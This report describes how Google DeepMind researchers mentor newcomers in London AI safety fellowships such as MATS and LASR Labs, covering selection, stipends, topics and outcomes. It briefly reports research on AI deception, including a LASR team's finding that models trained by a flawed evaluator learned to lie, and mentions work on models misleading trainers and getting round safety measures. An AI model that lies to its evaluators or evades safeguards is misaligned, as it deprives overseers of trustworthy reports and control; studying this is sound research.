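# Google DeepMind researchers as mentors in London's AI safety training programmes

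## How people enter AI safety research in Britain, and what a mentor does

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. London is the centre of the field in Britain. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its main safety teams there. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, is also based there, as is Apollo Research, a smaller organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

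People reach these employers by many routes, and a common one is a short, paid fellowship in which an established researcher supervises the newcomer's first paper in the field. The newcomer is called a fellow, and the researcher is called a mentor or, in some programmes, a supervisor. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, groups its fellows into streams, each with one or a few mentors, its own research subject and its own selection process. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) puts its fellows into teams of three or four. Google DeepMind staff mentor in both programmes.

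### Why the fellowships exist

A beginner in an older science would look for a university group and a doctoral supervisor, but AI safety has fewer of these. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that traditional institutions were leaving some necessary work undone, because the subject has no settled framework and AI was advancing faster than universities were used to. They were introducing a shared office they had founded and did not count university supervisors, so their argument is best read as the judgement of people who work in the field.

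Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that frontier AI companies look mainly for research ability, preferably already demonstrated, and engineering skill. He called a paper a "portable credential" that counts the same whether the author wrote it in a prestigious PhD or alone, so long as people have had time to notice that it is good. LASR Labs similarly offers applicants "a published result and evidence that you can do research". Hiring teams get more messages than they can read, so a mentor they already know probably helps an applicant's work get noticed.

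Another argument for mentoring is that feedback on research is slow. A programmer finds out within minutes or hours whether code works, but someone who picks a poor research problem may not find out for months. Nanda uses "research taste" to mean the judgement of which problem to take on, which experiment would settle it, and when to give up. In his 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he says such skills take a long time to gain but very little time to use. If he is right, someone with a full-time job at an AI company can guide several beginners' projects in an hour or two each per week, as the fellowships require. If beginners need close daily help, the format works only as far as somebody else provides it.

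Nanda, who has no PhD, told Wiblin, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, that the most famous doctoral supervisors are often the worst, because they have no time or never learned to manage people. But he said a PhD can be the better place to learn to set a research agenda (the questions and methods a researcher pursues over years), because doctoral students can do more or less as they like. A fellow has about three months and usually works on a problem close to the mentor's own.

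### From a first course to a job

Many people start with a taught course. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a machine-learning bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks. Its autumn 2026 run is from 5 October to 6 November. According to ARENA, the optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week building a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and studying how it works internally, a week on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and a week on testing models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They finish with a one-week project of their own. On most days, participants work through set programming exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. Applicants complete a form, a coding test and an interview. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend, and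 it does not promise that participants will produce a paper.

ARENA credits the interpretability part of its course to work by Anthropic and by Nanda and the Google DeepMind team. The topics include "pragmatic interpretability", the DeepMind team's name for choosing interpretability work by its measured usefulness on safety problems. A participant may have learned that team's view of what deserves study before applying to any mentor.

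The next step is a mentored fellowship, and ARENA names both MATS and LASR Labs among the places its alumni go. MATS applicants apply to particular tracks and mentors, so they largely settle their research subject at that stage. At LASR, a 13-week programme, fellows spend the first week reading and criticising a handful of proposed projects. They then state their preferences, and the staff form the teams. Over the remaining twelve weeks, each team writes and submits a paper.

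People don't have to take these steps in order. LASR's past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and chemists and physicists with doctorates who had never worked on AI safety. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience if they reason well.

Three months is often too short to finish a paper, let alone find a post, so funders and programmes offer more time. MATS gives selected fellows an extension of 6 to 12 months with continued mentorship and a slightly higher stipend, and many spend it in London. Its newer Residency, which opened to applicants in August 2026, supports researchers for 6 to 24 months while they pursue their own research agendas.

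After that comes a job or a PhD. LASR's alumni have gone to UK AISI, Apollo Research, the EU's AI Act office and OpenAI, and some do safety research as doctoral students. Finding a job can still be the hard step. Fox and colleagues wrote in LISA's early days that many strong people struggled to find a post after MATS or a relevant PhD because the field had so few. For people in that position, an extension may lead to a job or just fill the time until they find one.

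### The office in Shoreditch

Much of this happens at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office near Old Street. Open Philanthropy, which has funded LISA, describes it as a registered charity and research centre. It hosts ARENA, LASR Labs and the Pivotal fellowship, as well as research organisations such as Apollo and individual researchers. LISA offers the programmes desks with 24-hour access, meeting rooms, lunchtime talks and paper discussion groups. It also helps residents with immigration and accommodation, and charges long-term residents according to their circumstances.

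The practical benefit of a shared building is being near other researchers. An ARENA student eats lunch in the same building as people who finished the course a year ago and now work at Apollo. Fox and colleagues give the example of a ten-minute chat with someone who will look for flaws in your latest interpretability idea, which an ordinary rented office cannot provide.

Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who co-founded MATS, also co-founded LISA. MATS has since opened a London office of its own. Its fellows come there partly because some mentors live in Britain and partly because of visas. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for the programme, names London as the fallback for anyone who cannot get an American visa.

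### What the mentor supplies and what the programme supplies

A mentor first supplies a research question, or at least an area in which to look for one, but the amount of choice left to the fellow varies. MATS's *Program Overview*, written for an earlier cohort, describes fellow and mentor choosing the direction together, with fellows expected to become more independent over time. Nanda accepts applications on any interpretability problem, but he publishes a long list of problems he likes and says he is more excited by work that matches his interests. At LASR, fellows choose from a set of options.

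Nanda then advises the fellows each week on what to try next, while they write the code and run the experiments. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and exchanges some written messages with them between meetings. In meetings he may tell them to drop a line of work that has no prospects, suggest a cleaner experiment, propose another explanation for a result they like, or point to a paper that already did what they plan to do. He adds that some fellows mainly want a light-touch manager who keeps them accountable. He reports that past fellows found him good at spotting flaws and motivating them, but blunt, and that they had to work independently.

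Mentors also co-author the resulting paper. In Nanda's stream the two fellows normally share first authorship, and the supervisor's name comes near the end of the list, as is customary in the field. Mentors provide references and contacts too, and many LASR alumni keep working with their supervisors after the programme ends. LISA's founders said they would ask MATS mentors, among others, for references when deciding whom to admit as residents, and the earlier MATS extension also depended on the mentor's review. A mentor's opinion can therefore decide whether a fellow gets the next few months of support, regardless of the paper's quality.

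The programme supplies nearly everything else. For its January to April 2027 cohort, MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives each fellow on a technical track up to $16,000 a month for computing power to run experiments. LASR pays £15,000 for its 13 weeks and provides food, office space and flights. The programme, not Google, pays fellows who have a DeepMind mentor.

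Both programmes also employ people to support the research. MATS gives every fellow a research manager, and says its London managers offer technical guidance as well as professional coaching. One of them holds a doctorate in deep reinforcement learning, and another is a former fellow. LASR provides workshops on writing and engineering, career coaching and what it calls accountability and productivity assistance. When a mentor meets fellows once a week, much of the daily help comes from these staff. Their role overlaps somewhat with the mentor's, because research managers help fellows narrow down a project, and MATS has required a written plan stating what danger the project addresses and how the work would reduce it. The mentor and the fellow still mostly choose the problem.

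### Google DeepMind's safety teams and mechanistic interpretability

Google DeepMind's safety staff work on several problems. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an independent listing, includes a group on amplified oversight, which means helping people judge AI output they could not check unaided. Other groups assess dangerous capabilities, make models harder to misuse, and study how a system might escape human control. Nanda's interpretability team uses the internals of models to detect deception, explain worrying behaviour and monitor deployed systems, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a few senior people deal with the rest of the company, while most staff produce the evidence and code those people need to get a safety technique adopted.

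Nanda says he mentors because he enjoys supervising and can do more good by making ten or twenty other researchers better than by working alone. One chapter of The Inside View's podcast interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* covers how mentoring helped his own research. His employer benefits too, because a mentor sees a possible recruit at work for months, and DeepMind can learn more from this than from an interview. Arthur Conmy was Nanda's fellow at MATS, and in July 2025 he was running DeepMind's applied interpretability team under Nanda. These are mostly one enthusiastic mentor's reasons, and colleagues who mentor a single team for one season may have others.

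Many DeepMind mentors have worked on Nanda's subject, mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts. Training produces those parts by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, so the network works without anyone knowing how.

A small case shows what an explanation looks like. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, took up with Nanda the paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, and ARENA teaches the same material. Suppose that a text mentions a person with the invented name Orlen Tabb, and that a few sentences later the word "Orlen" appears again. A language model, which works by predicting the next word, will give "Tabb" a high probability, although it never met the name in training. (Real models split text into smaller pieces than words, which changes nothing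 here.)

The model does this with two attention heads in successive layers. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. The first head attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so the position of "Tabb" now carries the information "preceded by Orlen". When "Orlen" appears again, the second head compares it with all those records, finds the match at "Tabb", and raises the probability of "Tabb" as the next word. Researchers call this second head an induction head.

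Students can test this explanation of the attention head by feeding the model a string of random words twice, so that only the repetition can help it predict the next word. They check whether, on the second pass, the head draws on the word that followed the current word's first appearance. Then they switch the head off and see whether predictions on the repeated part get worse. A student can do all this on a small public model within days, which is part of the subject's appeal for a short fellowship. Finding out whether a large commercial model is deceiving its user is far harder. Researchers have tried other tools for that, including sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few features that people may be able to interpret.

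British AI safety research depends more on these mentors if Google DeepMind researchers supervise a large share of the newcomers who enter through London's programmes, and if they decide what those newcomers study. The share will differ according to whether one counts fellows, mentors or papers, and whether a mentor who later changes employer still counts as a DeepMind mentor. A fellow working on interpretability in an interpretability stream is weak evidence that the mentor chose the subject, since the fellow applied to that stream, perhaps straight from a course that had taught interpretability, and perhaps because it suits a twelve-week project. Better evidence would be a change in fellows' topics after a mentor gives up one line of research for another.

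## 2021 to early 2024: The first MATS cohorts and their heavy share of interpretability

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, first ran MATS as a small trial in the winter of 2021-22. The name stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, and alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. The name included "theory" because the organisers wanted more people to reason about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. Their mentor, Evan Hubinger, had done work of that kind.

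Nanda told The Inside View in 2023 that many talented people had wanted to do alignment research and that established researchers would have mentored them if someone had brought them ten good candidates, but that this was not happening on its own. He recalled that Hubinger cheerfully agreed to take seven people and set aside his Fridays for them. Open Philanthropy supported the programme with three grants totalling $195,000 to SERI's partner, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

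For the second cohort, in summer 2022, the organisers asked each mentor to write questions that would pick out people they would be happy to supervise. Under the plan in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), successful applicants would read for about ten hours a week for four weeks, try out a mentor in a two-week research sprint and, if all went well, spend eight weeks in Berkeley. They would get $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 for the third. One reader objected that the sprint would put off cautious candidates, because an undergraduate who failed it could lose the summer. The reader thought the format would do little harm if, among other things, more than 90% of people got through.

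According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, 31 fellows took part, with seven mentors from organisations such as OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MATS does not list DeepMind among these organisations.

### The first mentors from DeepMind

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher, seems to have been the first DeepMind mentor. She joined for the third cohort, in winter 2022-23. The call for applicants, *SERI MATS Program* (2022), lists her and Nanda among 17 mentors. Neither was on the previous summer's list.

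Nanda was still an independent researcher. He had left Anthropic, where he had worked with Chris Olah, a founder of the kind of interpretability research Nanda now does. On the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan said Nanda would join DeepMind's language model interpretability team at about the time the episode came out, in February 2023. MATS had planned for the third cohort to train online from 7 November 2022 and to work in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023. Nanda therefore started his stream before he worked at DeepMind, joined the company at about the time his first fellows finished, and kept mentoring in his spare time.

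The cohort had 58 fellows, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*, and some of them ran their own study group on mechanistic interpretability.

MATS told these applicants that mentors would choose the first research direction, but practice varied. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported for MATS that about a quarter of fellows in the next cohort, in summer 2023, had "total creative control". Another quarter had picked a project from a list or received one from their mentor, and the other half were somewhere in between. The cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. At least two of the mentors were from DeepMind, as Nanda and Krakovna both returned.

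### Supervising nine people in the evenings

In 2023, the interviewer from The Inside View asked Nanda why he was mentoring seven people, and Nanda said he was mentoring nine. He called himself "a fairly, but not incredibly, hands-off mentor". He tried to make research less miserable than it is for someone working alone, and he was surprised that a project could produce good work with about two hours of his time a week.

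Mentoring nine people with a project each would have taken him eighteen hours a week on top of his job, or about ten if most of them worked in pairs. He did it in the evenings and said this was partly because he was very extroverted. The interviewer had heard that his one-hour calls tended to last two hours.

Two hours a week was not unusual for a MATS mentor. Fellows surveyed by MATS in winter 2023-24 reported that the median mentor spent 2.0 hours a week communicating with each fellow, and the average was 3.0. Some mentors spent much less. One fellow with a remote mentor got 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and worked mostly alone. Nanda stood out for the number of people he took on. In the same interview, he estimated that only 30 to 50 people in the world were working on mechanistic interpretability, so nine fellows was a lot for one mentor to add, though he may have already counted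 some of them.

He was considering a larger role in leading DeepMind's interpretability team, and he thought that most of a year spent mentoring other people's projects had left him much better prepared for it.

### "A Toy Model of Universality"

One of the first papers from Nanda's stream was "A Toy Model of Universality", by the fellow Bilal Chughtai with Lawrence Chan and Nanda. It grew out of a puzzle in Nanda's earlier research.

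Other researchers had trained tiny neural networks on sums in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data. After much more training on the same data, they abruptly learned to do sums that were not in it, an effect called grokking. Nanda worked out how a one-layer network added numbers modulo 113 and found that it treated each number as a rotation. Adding 5 and 4 modulo 7 this way means turning a seven-sided shape by five-sevenths of a full turn and then by another four-sevenths. The total is nine-sevenths, which leaves the shape two-sevenths of a turn from where it started, so the answer is 2.

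The network stores a rotation as a cosine and a sine, and it combines two rotations with the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. It has not learned trigonometry in general. It has only memorised the values it needs for the 113 numbers that it can receive as input.

The original experiments had included another task, which this explanation didn't cover. The network received two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Rotations of a circle cannot reproduce this, because the order of two rearrangements often changes the result, while the order of two rotations never does.

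Nanda had no idea how a network solved this, and he raised it with people at a party. Sam Box and Joe Benton suggested that the answer involved representation theory, a branch of mathematics that replaces abstract operations with matrices. A matrix here is a grid of numbers that describes a movement such as a rotation or a reflection. If ρ(a) is the matrix for rearrangement a, the matrices must satisfy

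ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

for every pair, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. For five objects, one can take five points that are all equally far apart, which requires four dimensions. Each way of swapping the points around corresponds to exactly one rotation or reflection of the shape they form, and so to one four-by-four matrix. A network that has memorised these matrices can look up the two it needs, multiply them, and give the rearrangement whose matrix matches the result. Adding on the clock face is the simplest case of the same method, with rotations as the matrices.

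Box sent Nanda a first draft of this algorithm after the party. Chughtai's paper then covered many such systems of operations, called groups, including the one for the five objects. Nanda didn't tell the interviewer what Chan had contributed.

The title refers to universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on the same task arrive at the same internal solution. Interpretability researchers would like this to be true, because what they learn from one network would then hold for others. Groups make a good test, since each has several sets of matrices that differ in kind, and mathematicians have already listed them. The researchers trained networks on the same task from different random starting points and looked at which sets each had learned. A network usually learned several, and the selection changed from one run to the next. The networks learned sets with fewer dimensions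 slightly more often, but they did not reliably learn the ones a person would call simplest.

Nanda concluded that the strong form of the hypothesis, in which networks always learn the same algorithm, was false at least for these small models, though he doubted anyone had believed it. The results did not rule out a weaker form, in which networks learn algorithms from a limited set. He imagined researchers one day compiling a periodic table of algorithms by reverse-engineering several networks trained on each task.

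By the time of the interview someone had published a rebuttal, which Nanda had not read. He said they might have misunderstood the algorithm and that he was leaving it to Chughtai to find out. A later paper by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross, which MATS lists with its summer 2024 research, found structure in these networks that earlier work had missed. Wu and his co-authors used their account to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For the five-object task, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy in 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations, including Chughtai's, gave no useful guarantee. The 2023 paper's account of how the networks work was therefore probably incomplete, but its finding that networks vary from run to run does not depend on every detail of that account. Wu and his co-authors presented their work as a step towards unifying the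 earlier explanations.

Chughtai's mentor supplied the question, the previous result and the methods, and friends of the mentor supplied the main mathematical idea. Chughtai presented the resulting paper, which carried only the SERI MATS logo, at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### The winter 2023-24 cohort

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, gives the fullest numbers for an early cohort. Of 429 applicants, 63 became fellows for the ten-week research phase. The retrospective gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place but names 23 in another. Seven of those named, including Nanda, had mentored before. Krakovna was not on the list.

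Each mentor set their own test, and acceptance rates ran from 2.6% to 33%. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, then took 30 people into a remote training phase. For three weeks they watched him do research live, discussed papers and programmed in pairs. They then spent two weeks in pairs on a research problem of their own. Ten of them went on to Berkeley, chosen mostly for that last project, which they continued there. The pass rate of one in three was far below the 90% that the reader of the 2022 call had wanted, but one trainee who missed out wrote that the training had helped him decide whether to stay in the field. Another 14 people chose to sit in on the training knowing that they could not go further, so Nanda taught about four times as many people as he supervised.

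Rocket and colleagues sorted the fellows' final talks by subject. Interpretability of all kinds made up 52% of them, and mechanistic interpretability alone 37%. The organisers gave the whole first day of the two-day symposium to interpretability. Ryan Kidd of MATS later gave the split by fellow:

| Subject | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do | 18% |
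| Oversight and control (supervising AI systems, and limiting the damage from ones that misbehave) | 17% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 8% |
| Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system is safe) | 3% |

By this count about 28 fellows worked on interpretability, and Nanda supervised ten of them. Without his stream, interpretability would still have been the largest subject, at about 18 of the remaining 53 fellows. Interpretability had grown since the summer, when mechanistic interpretability accounted for only a fifth of final projects. Nanda's group had grown only from nine to ten, so most of the increase must have come from other mentors and their fellows, which shows that the subject was popular across the programme.

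MATS did not publish the mentors' employers, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of how many fellows worked under staff of the big AI companies. Mentors rated how far each fellow was motivated by reducing the risks of AI, and 85% of fellows scored 6 out of 10 or more. According to MATS, 27% of these fellows had a mentor at a big AI company, against 63% of those with lower scores, which implies that about a third of all fellows had one. At least ten fellows, or 16% of the cohort, had a DeepMind mentor, since Nanda mentored that many.

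### Choosing the mentors

MATS chose its mentors before its fellows. Prospective mentors filled in a form, and the programme's executive team considered how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of them, and their research and mentoring experience. The team also considered whether an unfamiliar line of work might open a new direction for the field, and what the mentor would do without MATS. A mentor with plenty of doctoral students would gain less from the programme than one with none.

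Finally, Rocket and colleagues considered the effect on the field as a whole. They estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers, so a programme with some 60 fellows in each cohort could unintentionally change what the field worked on by choosing too many mentors of one kind. They compared choosing mentors to building an investment portfolio, and argued that MATS should back several lines of research because nobody knew which would succeed.

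Money was short that winter, so the executive team also decided how many fellows each mentor could have, up to a limit that the mentor set. Rocket and colleagues wrote, as an example, that a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. Nanda got ten, so the team presumably valued his last few places more than extra places with other mentors.

Three-quarters of the mentors who answered the survey said mentoring took time from their own projects, and 95% said another fellow would have done so. Far fewer found that MATS had advanced their particular research agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attributed this gap to first-time mentors expecting more than a ten-week programme could deliver. These answers are some evidence against the idea that mentors use fellows as cheap labour for their own research, although fellows can follow a mentor's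 interests without helping the mentor much.

### Two remedies for too much interpretability

Rocket and colleagues concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented, though they did not claim that the work was bad. It was still popular with prospective fellows and mentors, which was part of the difficulty for a programme that wanted a wider range of research.

They proposed two remedies. An advisory board of senior figures in AI safety would help choose mentors, adding expert judgement and making MATS answerable to more people. MATS would also choose mentors and allocate places so that there was less mechanistic interpretability and more work on evaluations, oversight and control. Separately, it planned to take on mentors in AI governance, the study of laws and policies that might reduce the risks.

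Some readers wanted MATS to go further. Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, argued that the fellows' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". Because MATS chose the mentors and the mentors chose the fellows, he argued, the popularity of interpretability among fellows could not justify the number of places it received. He pointed to the ERA fellowship, another training programme, which was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance.

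Kidd replied that MATS had tried to recruit governance researchers but that few were available. In summer 2023 it had approached seven, and one was interested. For the following cohorts it approached 25 and found seven more who might be interested. He suspected that the many existing governance fellowships were using up the supply of researchers, and that MATS's association with technical alignment put some people off.

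Both accounts can be partly right. Akash's point holds within a cohort, since someone who gets through a ten-hour interpretability test is unlikely to want to study regulation. It explains less about the mix of mentors, which depends on who offers to mentor.

### What changed in summer 2024

The next cohort, in summer 2024, was much larger. MATS counts about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, including at least four mentors who worked on governance. That part of the plan went ahead, although governance mentors were a modest share of the total. Mentors had just over two fellows each on average, which by itself would reduce any one mentor's influence.

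It is harder to say whether interpretability shrank, because MATS's summary of the cohort lists mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, oversight and governance as subjects but gives no percentages. The cohort's papers include work on AI systems that mislead the people who train them, on ways of getting round safety measures, and on containing untrusted models. Interpretability was still well represented, with at least five papers. Nanda co-wrote two of these, both on sparse autoencoders, and one introduced a new way of training them.

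### Careers and what alumni reported

Before the career fair in the winter 2023-24 programme, 23 fellows named the organisations they most wanted to meet. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI came top, which bothered some readers of the retrospective. One reader thought most fellows would do more good at the government AI safety institutes, at METR (an independent body that tests AI models) or in new organisations.

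Nanda defended the fellows' choice in the same discussion, noting that as a DeepMind employee he was "obviously pretty biased". He argued that some safety research needs direct access to the most advanced models and that a company's safety team is a good place for a beginner to learn engineering. Fellows who wanted to continue in interpretability had few other employers to choose from; he mentioned Apollo Research and various academic groups. If so, the programme's emphasis on interpretability was also steering people towards the companies, including DeepMind.

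Mentors assessed 56 fellows and thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year and 41% could get a job offer from a company's safety team. These are guesses by people who had picked the fellows themselves. The fellows were less sure, and at the end of the programme more than 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field.

There is less evidence on what alumni went on to do. Kidd wrote in 2024 that 3.7% of the alumni MATS had surveyed were working on AI capabilities, making AI systems more powerful instead of safer. He gave the figure to reassure critics who feared that MATS was training staff for the companies' main business. It depends on who replied and how they described their jobs, and alumni who had left safety research may have been less inclined to answer.

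MATS had also asked alumni about pay after the summer 2023 programme. On average, they said they would have taken part for $2,160 a month, and 35% said they would have done it unpaid. MATS and its funding partner then cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which paid for about 18 more places. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that alumni were answering with hindsight, and that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the pay was too low. Any survey of alumni also misses people who were discouraged by a ten-hour test or an unpaid month of training.

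## 2023 to 2025: London programmes and university projects gain DeepMind supervisors

### Why MATS fellows came to London after Berkeley

In 2023 and 2024 MATS ran its main research phase in Berkeley, and most fellows who came to London did so afterwards, for the extension phase. One reason was immigration law. The United States typically limits visits by non-citizens to three months, and a ten-week research phase uses up most of that. Britain allowed fellows up to six months of independent research, according to MATS's review of the spring 2024 extension. Some fellows also had mentors who worked British hours. Fellows who moved into the LISA office together could keep seeing each other there. MATS called it the largest AI safety hub outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

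The spring 2024 extension ran from 1 April to 25 July, after the winter 2023-24 cohort. Fifty fellows applied and 36 got in, ten more than in the previous extension. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement and a research plan approved by MATS alumni and contractors. They also had to find their own funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks.

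About 16 of the 36 fellows worked from LISA in London, another 16 worked remotely, and four stayed in Berkeley. Of the fellows who had signed up for a desk at LISA, 58% came regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% came rarely or never.

Fellows usually had less contact with their mentors during the extension than in Berkeley. Alumni advised their successors to agree in advance how much support to expect and to plan for a mentor disappearing. As mentors became less involved, MATS's research managers, two of whom were in London by then, did more. They met fellows weekly and helped them get papers ready for conference deadlines. Fellows found the managers more useful than during the main phase, though some less experienced fellows were unsure what to ask them for.

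MATS also arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London offices, where fellows met senior safety researchers and pitched their projects. Nanda's fellows already had a DeepMind mentor, but the visit let the others meet people who might later hire or work with them. Fellows at LISA could also hear weekly talks by their peers and by organisations such as Apollo Research.

### What the extension led to

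Nearly all the fellows had applied because ten weeks had been enough to start a project but not to finish it. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could judge. According to MATS, about 75% published a paper, a blog post or code. MATS also reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but it describes this in one place as a share of the whole cohort and in another as a share of those who published, so the figure for the cohort is either 57% or about 43%.

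The career results come from 18 people who answered a survey or gave an interview about five months after the extension ended. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, another four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, so working full-time did not necessarily mean having an employer. Four were doing PhDs. Half the cohort did not reply, and people with good news may have been more willing to respond.

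Many fellows wanted to join the safety team of a frontier AI company, but MATS could not find one clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and succeeded. One fellow joined such a company in a technical job outside safety. The winter cohort's mentors had thought that 41% of their fellows could get an offer from a company's safety team. That estimate looks too high, even though there were few openings and five months is a short time to get hired. By December 2024, the visit to DeepMind had not helped anyone get a job there.

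One fellow co-founded the interpretability organisation Decode Research. By that autumn, LASR Labs listed Decode among its past supervisors' employers. A person could therefore go from being supervised to working at an organisation that supplied supervisors within about a year, without working at DeepMind in between.

Nanda also influenced fellows he did not supervise. When MATS asked people what had helped them learn the technical side, those in interpretability usually mentioned his training period and existing software such as TransformerLens, a library he created for examining the insides of language models.

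### From AI Safety Hub Labs to LASR Labs

LASR Labs began as AI Safety Hub Labs, run by AI Safety Hub, a small British organisation. Open Philanthropy gave the organisation £37,359 to match students with mentors. The summer 2023 programme had no money to pay participants, who worked full-time or part-time for 12 weeks. AI Safety Hub (2023) named 22 of them, in five teams of four or five. Each team had one supervisor and aimed to write a conference-style machine-learning paper.

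None of the five supervisors worked at DeepMind, and some were still doctoral students. Imperial College London's *Current members* lists Francis Rhys Ward as a PhD student there from 2020 to 2025, studying deception in AI agents. Two other supervisors, Lewis Hammond and Joar Skalse, were doctoral students at Oxford.

Ward's team also worked on deception. He and others had already formally defined deception for AI systems in terms of what a system believes and intends. The five participants studied belief. They first checked whether a language model's statements about a scenario were consistent with each other, since it is hard to say that a model believes something if it keeps changing its answer. Consistency improved as models used more computing power in training and in answering.

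The team then trained models with rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, so that a false answer sometimes earned the same reward as a true one. The models learned to lie, and tests suggested that they did not always believe what they were saying. Larger models learned to lie specifically in the cases the evaluator got wrong, and they needed fewer of its mistakes to learn this. They also lied in other situations. The team studied only lies taught by a faulty reward, which are easier to study than lies a model tells its makers because it has aims of its own.

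Ward supplied the definition, and the participants ran the experiments that his earlier paper had left undone. Much the same happened with Nanda and Chughtai in the universality paper, so a mentor's influence over a beginner's research topic doesn't seem to depend on who employs the mentor. Felix Hofstätter, one of Ward's five participants, later joined Apollo and supervised a LASR team himself.

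Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea supervised a team that studied how reinforcement learning changes what a language model relies on. The largest model they used was GPT-2 Large, which had 774 million parameters and was already four years old. The participants warned that their results might not hold for larger models.

The organisers renamed the programme London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs in 2024. According to LASR Labs, three people from the previous cohort had by then joined the government's AI Safety Institute, and another had joined the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Open Philanthropy later gave LASR £230,010 for its fellowship. By the spring 2025 round, the programme was full-time and paid participants £11,000 for 13 weeks.

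### Who proposes the question

LASR's fellows spend the extra week, at the start of the programme, comparing projects before they join a team. LASR argues that this is worth a week because two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. Choosing is hard for beginners, but in a week they can at least hear the case for several research agendas and look for the weak points in each.

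The fellows choose from projects that others have prepared. One participant in the summer 2024 round praised LASR's staff for finding "exceptional research mentors with well-scoped projects", which suggests that supervisors choose and narrow the research question before the fellows arrive. Staff assign the teams, so a fellow can end up on a second or third choice.

MATS fellows commit to a mentor much earlier than LASR fellows do, by applying to that mentor's stream, and have usually ruled out the other mentors before the programme starts. They may then have more freedom over their research question, though some mentors provide one. LASR fellows can compare supervisors' projects before choosing one, but have less say over what the project is.

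LASR Labs argues that three or four people working full-time on one paper can do more rigorous research than programmes built around individual mentoring or open-ended exploration. MATS fellows working alone or in pairs have fewer people to share the work, but they also need fewer people to agree before dropping an idea that isn't working.

Supervisors also have less to do under this arrangement. LASR selects applicants with a skills test and an interview, and its staff keep the teams on schedule. MATS mentors have usually had to write a selection test and judge the answers. A DeepMind researcher with time to supervise one team for three months might well agree to do so at LASR but not to run a MATS stream.

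LASR's publication record is good for a programme of this length. Four of the five 2023 teams had a paper accepted at a workshop or conference, and all five 2024 papers got into workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference. LASR Labs says that half of its spring 2025 papers were accepted at the main NeurIPS conference, and that one was selected for a talk there, which few accepted papers are. It also says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. This figure is hard to compare with the 61% from the MATS extension because LASR doesn't say how it counted or how long after the programme it asked.

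### DeepMind staff at LASR

In its October 2024 call for spring 2025 applicants, LASR Labs said its past supervisors had come from Apollo Research, Decode Research and leading British universities. The call did not mention Google DeepMind. In the next call, for summer 2025, LASR listed DeepMind first, followed by UK AISI and the universities. The first DeepMind supervisor therefore seems to have arrived with the spring 2025 cohort, which worked from 10 February to 9 May, about two years after DeepMind staff began mentoring at MATS.

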